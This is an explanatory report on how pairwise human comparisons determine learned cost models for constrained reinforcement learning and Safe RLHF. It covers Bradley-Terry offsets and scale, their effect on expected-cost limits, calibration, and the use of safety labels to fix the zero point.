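# Recovering absolute costs and rewards from pairwise comparisons

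## How are costs learned from comparisons, and what is an expected-cost limit?

In machine learning, a cost model is a learned function that assigns a number to an outcome, with higher numbers meaning more harm. Engineers use cost models to train robots and language models to do their work well without causing too much harm. The training data often consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the worse of two outcomes. A model can learn to rank outcomes from many such comparisons. However, a safety requirement usually limits the average cost, which depends on the sizes of the costs as well as their order. Recovering absolute costs means inferring those sizes, or enough about them to enforce the limit, from comparisons that don't record them.

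### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced a set of simulated tasks that researchers still build on. In the task named Goal, a small robot has to drive into a circle marked on the floor. Each time it arrives, the circle moves to a new place. The floor also has hazards, which are round patches that the robot can drive through but should not. The harder version adds vases, which are small blocks that the robot should not touch or push. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every attempt, so the robot cannot rely on a memorised route. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended these tasks on newer software.

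The cost is easy to write down here because the simulator tracks the position of every hazard. By default, the cost is 1 for each time step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 for every other step. Costs are harder to specify outside a simulator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the example of robots and self-driving cars, which should avoid things like possible collisions and uncomfortable manoeuvres. These are difficult to quantify, and people disagree about them. A handwritten formula can also leave something out, as Ray and colleagues discuss.

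The designers might instead show people two recorded runs and ask which was safer. Someone who has no idea whether a hard swerve past a pedestrian should cost 3 or 30 can often say immediately that it was worse than a slow stop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons over numerical scores for roughly this reason, since people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

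### The constrained problem

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent taking each possible action in its current state (for the robot, what its sensors register). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. At every step the agent earns a reward, here mostly for getting closer to the goal, and incurs a cost, here 1 or 0. The cumulative cost of a trajectory is the sum of its step costs. Many papers multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor a little below 1, so that later costs count for less. Without discounting, a run in which the robot spends 30 steps inside hazards has a cumulative cost of 30.

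Both the layout and the actions involve chance, so one policy produces cheap runs and expensive ones. Its expected cumulative cost is the average over all of them. Four equally likely runs that cost 0, 10, 20 and 50 give an expected cost of 20. The constrained problem is then:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R and C are the cumulative reward and cumulative cost of a trajectory, E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and d is the cost limit. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process. Other kinds of limit exist, but *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted one in the field. In its experiments, d is 25 and a policy counts as safe when its average cost over 128 test runs stays below that, so a single run with a cost of 50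 is not by itself a violation.

With a limit, designers don't have to choose in advance how much to subtract from the reward for each collision. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the robot tasks, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers fix the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the most profitable policy. If they instead set a limit on the collision rate, the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets the limit. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the right fine from a safety requirement before running the training. They also say that safety tends to have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further brings no useful gain, and that a threshold is a natural way to express this.

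The adjustable fine has a mathematical counterpart in the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with a single objective:

L = E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d)

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy so as to increase L, with λ held where it is. The second changes λ, with η as a small step size:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (estimated E[C] − d))

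Suppose d is 25, η is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. A batch of runs with an average cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, to 0.65, so collisions count more in the next policy update. If the average then drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises when the cost is above the limit and can fall once the policy has become cautious.

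The update of λ uses only one number from the batch, the estimated average cost. The update is the same whether every run had a cost of 40 or half had a cost of 0 and half had 80, and it doesn't depend on which runs were worse than others. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the multiplier's objective for a fixed policy with mean cost c as λ(d − c), which depends on the costs only through c. The true mean is not available during training, so practical algorithms estimate it from sampled runs, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes.

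With true costs, the method holds expected cost close to the limit. Over the 18 robot tasks with hazards, Ray and colleagues found that adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm, PPO, cut the excess over the limit to about 3% of plain PPO's, but also cut the reward to about a quarter of plain PPO's. Even with true costs, the policy overshoots the limit if the multiplier λ reacts too slowly, and λ and the policy can oscillate. So when a policy breaks its limit in later experiments, the cause may be wrong costs or a lagging multiplier, and telling which requires a comparison run with true costs.

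When a cost model supplies the costs, the estimate of E[C] is an average of that model's outputs. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), for instance, used a moving average of them while training a language model. The multiplier's behavior therefore depends on the level of those outputs.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of judging trajectory A worse than trajectory B depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing Ĉ for the learned cumulative cost:

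P(A worse than B) = σ(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

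Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the answers people gave. The cross-entropy loss measures the misfit. For a single pair, it is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. Suppose the cost model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, and the annotator judges A worse. The gap is 1, so P = σ(1) = 0.731 and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.

The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each score, is −(1 − P) = −0.269 for A and +0.269 for B. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. If the annotator had judged B worse, the loss would have been 1.313 and the gradients +0.731 for A and −0.731 for B. The gradients shrink as the scores come to agree with the annotator's judgment. If A already scored 5 points above B and the annotator judged A worse, the gradient for each score would have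 a size of only about 0.007.

In the robot task, Ĉ(A) is a sum of learned step costs, so judgments of whole runs can train a function that scores single steps. The annotator doesn't say which moment of the run was bad, so each comparison pushes the cost of every step in A in the same direction, weighted by the discount factor if there is one. Crossing empty floor happens in both good and bad runs, so over many comparisons the pushes on its cost roughly cancel. Entering a hazard happens more often in runs that people judge worse, so its cost rises overall.

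The Bradley-Terry model is much older than its use in machine learning. In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on rating chess players from their results, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in an article on the design of experiments. *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley's later survey of the method, lists food technology, marketing research and sports among its main applications. A taster, for example, can say which of two samples is better without rating either on a scale.

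In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, estimating rewards instead of the qualities of foods or players. They trained a reward model on human choices between clips while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. They used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. With about an hour of feedback, they also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula.

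The pairwise loss used to learn rewards can also learn costs with a change of sign, because a person's preference for a run is evidence that its reward is higher or that its cost is lower. Ray and colleagues wrote that it would be straightforward to learn cost functions with the techniques used to learn reward functions from human data. OpenAI nevertheless listed combining constraints with human preferences, for costs as well as rewards, among its open problems. Dai and colleagues later applied the pairwise loss to the harmfulness of a language model's answers, together with yes-or-no safety labels, and Li and colleagues have applied it to robots and simulated driving.

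The assumption about human judgment has always been approximate. Under the formula, mistakes become extremely rare as the gap between two outcomes grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as a standard assumption, but notes that it can be limiting. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps absolute ratings as supplementary data.

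### What a constant does to a limit

Add 100 to both scores in the worked example, so that A stands at 102 and B at 101. The gap is still 1, and so the probability, the loss and the gradient are all unchanged. No comparison can reveal the addition. (It is one of several things that comparisons leave undetermined.)

This is harmless for ordinary reward maximisation. If a reward model scores every trajectory 100 points too high, the expected reward of every policy rises by 100, so the best policy stays the same. Christiano and colleagues could therefore shift their learned rewards to an average of zero, noting that the comparisons did not determine the position of the rewards anyway. However, adding a positive constant to each step, rather than to each trajectory, favours longer trajectories, so it is harmless only where all trajectories have the same length.

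However, adding a constant to every cost can change which policies meet a fixed limit. If the cost model adds k to the cost of every trajectory, the condition becomes E[C] + k ≤ d, which is the same as changing the limit from d to d − k. The invented figures below show three policies under a limit of 25.

| Policy | Expected reward | True expected cost | Learned cost, 20 too low | Learned cost, 20 too high |
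|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 10 | −10 | 30 |
| Moderate | 12 | 24 | 4 | 44 |
| Reckless | 18 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

With true costs, the moderate policy is chosen. If the estimated costs are 20 points too low, all three policies meet the limit and the reckless one is chosen, at a true cost of 40. If they are 20 points too high, no policy meets the limit. The cost model ranks the policies correctly in all three cases.

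Adding the same constant to every cost distorts the Lagrangian method's update of λ but not its policy update. For a given λ, adding k to every cost changes the objective L by −λk for every policy, so the policy update is unaffected. In the earlier example, a batch of runs with a true average cost of 40 should have raised λ from 0.5 to 0.65. If each run is scored 20 points too low, the batch appears to average 20, and λ, the fine for collisions, falls to 0.45 even though the robot is well over its limit.

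In practice, the limit in the learned problem is usually zero. Li and colleagues write it as E[Ĉ] ≤ 0, because when comparisons are needed, nobody has written down the cost function or the limit d, and the model has to learn both. This convention loses nothing by itself, since if Ĉ equalled C − d for every trajectory, the average of Ĉ would be at most zero exactly when the average of C was at most d. But the theory of constrained problems was developed for a different kind of cost. Lambert describes the costs of control engineering as physical, measurable and given, and human preferences as relational and unstable. An engineer who measures a cost knows where its zero is, but a cost model trained on comparisons has to get its zero from another source, along with magnitudes that make the average correct.

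The learned limit is equivalent to the true one if both allow the same policies, meaning that a policy satisfies E[Ĉ] ≤ 0 exactly when it satisfies E[C] ≤ d. When does a cost model trained on comparisons meet this condition?

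## What do comparisons reveal about absolute values?

Suppose a test car records three drives, one ending in a slow stop, one in a hard swerve past a pedestrian and one in a collision, with true costs of 0, 10 and 50. People can rank the drives by comparing them in pairs, but many other sets of costs give the same ranking. Costs of 100, 110 and 150 shift the scale's zero point. Costs of 0, 1 and 5 change its unit. Costs of 0, 40 and 50 change the spacing, putting the swerve closer to the collision than to the stop.

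Changing the unit of learned cost doesn't change which policies meet the learned limit of zero. Tripling every learned cost triples the average and leaves it on the same side of zero, although λ then reacts three times as strongly to each violation. Misplacing the zero shifts every policy's expected cost by the same amount, as it did for the cautious, moderate and reckless policies, whereas an error in the spacing between costs shifts some policies' expected costs more than others'.

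### Where the scale starts

For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt x with a response y, and annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a cost model adds some amount b(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x. The probability of judging response y worse than response y′ is then

σ([Ĉ(x, y) + b(x)] − [Ĉ(x, y′) + b(x)])

= σ(Ĉ(x, y) − Ĉ(x, y′))

Adding a prompt offset b(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the training loss, because b(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, and no number of comparisons within prompts can determine it. Scores from different prompts are therefore not comparable, which is a problem when selecting the most harmful answers in a dataset, for instance.

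Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for rewards and show that offsets raise the value of the best policy by their average over the prompts. Users choose the prompts, so every policy gets the same ones, and its expected cost also shifts by the average of b(x). Suppose half of the prompts are about gardening, with an offset of 0, and half are about medicines, with an offset of −4. Every policy's expected cost then appears 2 points lower than it is, so a policy that exceeds its limit by 1.5 appears to be 0.5 below it.

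Statisticians remove the ambiguity with a convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes a family of these conventions, including setting the average score or the score of one chosen item to zero. Chi and colleagues require the average reward to be zero over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. Such a rule makes the scores unique but gives no information about their absolute level. If most of the responses in that distribution are harmful, zero falls in the middle of the harmful responses, and a policy exactly as harmful would meet a limit of zero.

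Runs of a robot have the same problem if they are equally long. Suppose the cost model adds 0.02 to the cost of every step. Over 1,000 steps this adds 20 to the cost of a run. Both runs in a comparison gain 20, so all the probabilities stay the same, yet none of the three policies in the earlier table would meet the limit of 25. With an error of −0.02 per step, even the reckless one would. Someone who inspected the learned step costs might not notice either error, because 0.02 is small next to the cost of 1 for a step inside a hazard. (Discounting shrinks the total. With γ = 0.99 the error adds up to about 2.)

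Comparing runs of different lengths can expose a constant error per step. An error of 0.02 per step adds 10 to the total of a 500-step run and 20 to that of a 1,000-step run, so it changes the gap between them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed what unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise can determine. Comparisons of complete runs determine total rewards up to a constant added to every run. Comparisons of fragments of any length determine all rewards exactly, except those of events that cannot happen. Fragments fix the constant because they can be empty, and an empty fragment has a total reward of zero by definition.

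In practice, an annotator would have to say whether one second of driving is worse than nothing, and it is hard to know what people would mean by their answer. Even a reliable answer would only determine where zero cost lies, and somebody would still have to decide how much total cost is acceptable.

### Mistakes as a measure of distance

Comparisons can say more about the spacing, provided that people make mistakes in the right way. The Bradley-Terry formula can be turned around:

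Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability of judging A worse than B, and the right-hand side is the log-odds of that judgment. Suppose people judge the swerve worse than the slow stop in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and the collision worse than the swerve in 982 of another 1,000. The log-odds are 1 and 4, so the collision is four times as far from the swerve as the swerve is from the stop, which matches the true costs of 0, 10 and 50. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows more generally that the logistic loss is lowest when each difference in score equals the log-odds, which is the true difference if people follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

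Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones when the noise is the kind that Bradley-Terry assumes. They add that many other kinds of noise don't have this property.

The recovered scores are measured in units of annotator noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher biased value. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices follow Bradley-Terry, and the difference between two scores is the difference in true value divided by the noise scale. With a noise scale of 10, true costs of 0, 10 and 50 come out as 0, 1 and 5. With half as much noise, the same costs come out as 0, 2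 and 10.

The comparisons also cannot show how noisy the annotators were. Sun and colleagues calculate that, when the values of the responses are normally distributed, 67.5% of labels are correct if the annotators' ability multiplied by the spread of the values is 1, and 77.8% if the product is 2. Careful annotators who compare similar responses can thus produce the same data as careless annotators who compare very different ones. The finite-budget bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise depends on the noise only relative to the variation in reward. Before an engineer can apply a limit of 25 hazard steps to a model trained this way, they need to find out how many hazard steps one unit of its score represents.

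### What error-free judgments leave open

Suppose instead that people always correctly pick the worse drive. They judge the swerve worse than the stop in every comparison, and the collision worse than both. Costs of 0, 1 and 5 fit these judgments, but so do costs of 0, 40 and 50 or 0, 1 and 1,000. Any increasing transformation of the costs predicts every judgment correctly.

The loss doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be if annotators always judge A worse than B, because widening the gap always lowers it. Widening the gap from 1 to 5 cuts the loss per comparison from 0.313 to 0.0067, and a gap of 10 cuts it to 0.00005. Ford found the general condition for finite scores in 1957, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* restates it in terms of sports. Finite scores exist only if the teams cannot be split into two groups such that one group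 won every game against the other. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) mentions the simplest case, a player who has won at least once and never lost, whose estimated score goes to infinity. The collision's estimated score does the same if the judgments are error-free.

Real training runs end with finite scores because engineers stop training early or penalise large scores, and because a neural network can't move each score independently. These constraints then determine the spacing between scores. If we compare each pair of the three drives once without error, give each drive its own score, and add a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores, the best fit is −2.9, 0 and 2.9. With a multiplier of 0.001 instead, it is −4.7, 0 and 4.7. The swerve's score is exactly halfway between the other two in both cases, and would be whether its true cost was 10 or 49, because the labels would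 be the same.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the drift of preference probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. It adds a penalty to the training objective, which slows the growth of the gaps between scores and gives the objective a finite optimum. However, the scores at that optimum still depend on the penalty, which contains no information about harm.

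Even if people make no mistakes, their comparisons can reveal some of the spacing between costs when the cost of a run is the sum of its step costs. For example, if people judge a run with two swerves worse than a run with one collision, then a collision costs less than two swerves. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments the error-free order of all fragments determines the rewards except for their unit, while in others many different spacings remain possible. This method doesn't work when a whole response gets a single score, as in a language model, because there are no step costs to add up.

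### Why large gaps are hard to measure

Even if people follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, large gaps in value are hard to measure. At a gap of 7, annotators pick the wrong outcome with probability 1/(1 + e^7), or about once in 1,100 comparisons. At a gap of 10, they do so about once in 22,000. Someone who collected 1,000 comparisons of one pair with a gap of 7 would have a 40% chance of seeing no mistakes, and in that case could not tell whether the gap was 7, 10 or 20.

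Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a bound on the error of a learned gap, and the bound shows the same effect. It contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the probability of the preference. The factor is 4 when people are evenly split and about 1,100 when the gap is 7. They advise comparing items that are fairly close in reward.

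One could follow that advice by measuring a large gap in stages. Suppose four outcomes between a mild one and a severe one split a gap of 10 into five gaps of 2. People would then get about 12% of the comparisons wrong at each stage. With 500 comparisons per stage, the sum of the five estimates has a standard error of about 0.3. If all 2,500 comparisons were instead between the two extremes, people would most likely make no mistakes, and the data would give no finite estimate. But measuring in stages requires outcomes of intermediate harm, many judgments of each pair, and annotators whose noise stays the same across the scale.

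Preference datasets for language models rarely have many judgments of each pair. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once. They contrast this with a public chatbot ranking based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. If each response had its own score, a dataset with one comparison per response would behave like error-free data, whatever the annotators' error rate, because each response would have either won or lost its only comparison. Any information about the spacing between scores has to come from the network, which gives similar responses similar scores and so can combine the judgments about them.

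The frequencies may also fail to measure how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to an answer. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. People would choose the better version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. More comparisons don't help, because agreement among annotators shows how easily they can see which answer is worse, even when the difference is trivial.

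### When people do not follow the formula

The formula requires the log-odds to add up. If A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 2, then A has to beat C with log-odds of 3. Real judgments can violate this, for example when people look closely at some pairs and hardly at others. (Some reward models relax the assumption by learning a variance as well as a score.)

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training moves towards the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true preference probabilities. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is averaged over the compared pairs, so pairs that appear more often in the dataset count for more. The learned scores therefore depend on which comparisons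 somebody chose to collect, as well as on what people think of the outcomes.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example showing that even the order can come out wrong. The version here adds numbers and replaces reward with harm. People judge A worse than B in 52.5% of comparisons, A worse than C in 52.5%, and B worse than C in 62.2%, so A is the worst outcome. The log-odds are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, but the formula would require 0.6 between A and C. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives A a score of 0.27, B a score of 0.33 and C a score of 0, which makes B the worst. If people's judgments stay the same but the dataset contains ten times as many comparisons between A and B as between the other pairs, the best fit makes A the worst.

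Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of producing data that satisfy the formula exactly, in which one source generates the preferred responses and another independently generates the rejected ones. The learned score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two sources' probabilities of producing it. A cost model trained on such data would give a score of about 3 to a response that the source of rejected responses is 20 times as likely to produce as the other source, since ln 20 is about 3. A mildly rude answer and instructions for making a poison would get the same score if they had the same ratio. The spacing between scores therefore doesn't measure the amount of harm, even though the data fit the formula exactly.

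In one experiment with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues generated one set of comparisons from true scores and another from evenly spaced scores in the same order. Models trained on the second set ordered pairs more accurately, especially when they had few comparisons. Accuracy on pairs is the usual test of a reward model, and it can evidently improve when the data no longer contain the original spacing.

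### Uses that need only the order

Some uses of a reward model don't require absolute values. A common one is to generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves that choice unchanged. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only has to preserve the order of the true rewards, and that Bradley-Terry is only one way to do this. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the other response. In more than 12,000 training runs with six base language models, they found this an effective alternative.

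Their argument covers choosing among samples and contextual bandits, which are single-step decision problems. It doesn't extend to every problem involving chance. If one policy sometimes leads to the best outcome and sometimes to the worst, and another always leads to a middling outcome, then which policy is better depends on where the middling outcome lies between the other two. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small environments in which a wrong reward function fits every possible error-free comparison, but the best policy under it differs from the truly best one.

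Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result for language models, that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those available. In their example, model B gives slightly better answers to two prompts, each worth 0.2, and model A corrects a critical medical error on a third, worth 100. B wins two of the three comparisons. Such trade-offs seem to occur in practice. When they trained a model with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts they tracked ended with a higher loss than at the start.

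The two positions are compatible, because Sun and colleagues are concerned with picking a good response and Whitfill and Slocum with weighing gains on one prompt against losses on another. A limit on expected cost belongs with the second kind of problem, since it averages over prompts and over chance. It is also more demanding than choosing the best policy, because it needs a zero. (A limit on the difference from a reference policy would at least make constant errors cancel.)

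### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers often call a reward or cost model well calibrated, which can mean any of three things. The loosest meaning is that the model ranks outcomes correctly. The second is that its preference probabilities are correct: when it predicts an 80% chance that people will judge A worse than B, they do so about 80% of the time. The third is that its absolute level is correct, so a score of zero marks the limit and averages of the scores can be trusted. Changes to the learned costs affect these properties differently.

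| Change to the learned costs | Order | Preference probabilities | Policies that meet E[Ĉ] ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 to every cost | Same | Same | Can change |
| Add b(x) under each prompt x | Same within a prompt | Same within a prompt | Can change |
| Double every cost | Same | Change | Same |
| Stretch only the highest costs | Same | Barely change if the gaps were already large | Can change |

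Researchers usually measure the second property. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, defines calibration as the gap between predicted and actual probabilities. The usual statistic is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

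In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) applied this statistic to the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that were trained with Bradley-Terry. Each prompt in this benchmark comes with four candidate responses, one of them correct, except in a category with several correct answers, which they left out. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. They then sorted the predictions into ten bins and checked how often the responses in each bin were correct.

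Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. Among the benchmark's categories, it was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in the first two categories, while a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

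The strong calibration result for safety doesn't establish a zero point for the scores. Under the Plackett-Luce model, adding 100 to the scores of all four responses leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the calibration error stays the same. The test can detect a wrong unit, because doubling a gap of 1 between two scores raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. A wrong unit is also easy to correct. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a scale and an offset to the gaps between scores on half of a test set, and measured a calibration error of only 2.76% on the other half. The offset applies to the gap between two responses, so it doesn't set a zero for either response's score.

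A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that large gaps are right. If the true gap is 7 and the model estimates 10, the predicted probability is 99.995% instead of 99.91%. With ten equal-width bins, all gaps above 2.2 fall in the last bin. The mistake would barely change the calibration error, but it adds 3 to the learned cost of the worse outcome every time that outcome occurs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that uses such as safety gating, where a system blocks responses based on their scores, need a further calibration step. That step needs information about single outcomes, such as whether a given response is safe, to set the scale's zero point.

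## Can safety labels fix the zero point?

Someone who reads a single answer and calls it unsafe supplies information that no comparison contains. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on such safety labels as well as on comparisons. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's preferences.)

### Three terms in one loss

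Take two answers to the same prompt, and let A be the one that annotators judged more harmful. Write s = +1 for an answer they labelled unsafe and s = −1 for one they labelled safe. The loss for this pair is

−ln σ(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B)) − ln σ(s(A) · Ĉ(A)) − ln σ(s(B) · Ĉ(B))

The first term is the ordinary ranking loss. The other two are classification terms, one for each answer. A classification term is small when the score has the same sign as the label and grows when the sign is wrong, so training moves unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

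In the earlier example, A scored 2 and B scored 1, and the ranking loss was 0.313. Suppose annotators labelled A unsafe and B safe. A is on the correct side of zero, so its classification loss is only 0.127. B is on the wrong side, and its loss is 1.313. The ranking loss pushes A up and B down with equal strength (0.269 each). The labels add an upward push of 0.119 on A and a downward push of 0.731 on B, so B falls much faster than A rises.

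Unlike the ranking term, the classification terms change when a constant is added to both scores. Adding 100 raises B's classification loss to about 101. Subtracting 1.5, which puts A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, cuts their total classification loss from 1.44 to 0.95.

### The imagined answer on the boundary

Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too. For each prompt, imagine an answer y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. The probability of judging an answer y worse than y₀ is then

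σ(Ĉ(y) − Ĉ(y₀)) = σ(Ĉ(y))

A safety label is one more comparison, between y and y₀, whose score is always known. Calling y unsafe amounts to judging it worse than y₀, and calling it safe amounts to judging it better. Nobody has to write y₀ or know what it would contain.

Safety labels can also reveal a prompt offset, because the boundary between safe and unsafe answers has a cost of zero for every prompt. If the cost model scored all answers about medicines 4 points too low, some of the unsafe ones would fall below zero and their classification losses would rise. This works best for prompts that have both safe and unsafe answers. When every answer to a prompt is safe, the labels only show that all the costs are below zero. For two safe answers, scores of −11 and −12 give a lower classification loss than −1 and −2, and the same ranking loss.

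Such prompts were common. In the first round of data collection, about 41% of the pairs contained two safe answers, 44% two unsafe ones, and 15% one of each. By the third round, when the model being trained had become much safer, 83% of the pairs contained two safe answers. For these pairs, the level of the scores depends largely on what the network learned from other prompts and on any penalty for large scores.

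If annotators disagree about an answer, the classification terms pull its score towards the log-odds of an unsafe label. An answer that 80% of people call unsafe would get a score of ln 4, or about 1.4, from these terms alone, and an answer on which people split evenly would get zero. Distance from zero therefore partly measures how sure people are about the label. (A model can even get every label right and still give the wrong average cost.)

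### Where the annotators drew the line

The annotation method comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset by an overlapping team. Annotators first check a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and terrorism. They may label the answer safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then see several answers to one prompt, with the labels attached, and rank them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

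Judging the question and answer together matters because the pair can be safe even when the question asks for something harmful. For example, if someone asks for help with shoplifting, an answer that explains the legal consequences can make the pair safe.

Annotators had to rank answers labeled harmless above those labeled harmful, but they could flag labels they thought were wrong for the researchers to correct. About 70 people did the work, chosen from roughly 200 candidates by a test on which they had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers.

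In the larger version of the dataset, with 333,963 labels, annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91% of the time. Random safety labels in the same proportions of safe and unsafe would have agreed about 51% of the time. The judgments that set the zero point are therefore considerably more consistent than those that order the answers.

The zero point still depends on what somebody chose to count as unsafe. One of the 14 categories is "Controversial topics, politics", so an answer can count as unsafe for its politics alone. A team with a different list would put zero somewhere else, and the training method would work the same way.

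### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues first state the safety requirement for every single answer: Ĉ(y, x) ≤ 0 for all prompts x and all answers y that the language model generates. They then give this up, because it is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and require instead that

E[Ĉ] + δ ≤ 0

Dai and colleagues write the extra offset as d, but this report uses δ because d already stands for the cost limit. The offset is meant to control how likely the language model is to give harmful answers. With δ = 0, the average cost may be at most zero, and with δ = 3, at most −3. They set δ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the second and third.

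Limiting the average score controls this probability only loosely. If 80% of the answers score −6 and 20% score 9, the average is exactly −3, yet one answer in five is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe answers offset unsafe ones. It can happen even when the labels are correct, as in this example, where every score has the right sign.

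*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the training also doesn't guarantee that the finished model stays within the limit on new prompts. Its method, HC-RLHF, therefore adds a statistical guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. Another successor, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs and not just their mean, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

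### What the labels added

Dai and colleagues tested whether the labels mattered by training a second cost model on only the first round's harmlessness comparisons. The table gives each model's accuracy on test data.

| Training data for the cost model | Accuracy on comparisons | Accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 69.5% | 55.4% |
| Comparisons and safety labels | 74.5% | 95.6% |

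The model trained only on comparisons was little better than chance at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues report that the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold would have worked. An arbitrary zero alone can't explain this, because moving the threshold would have corrected it. Offsets that differ between prompts would produce such an overlap, but a weak model could too.

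The labels also raised accuracy on comparisons by 5 points. This may be partly because the annotation rules required annotators to order the answers by their labels whenever one was safe and the other unsafe.

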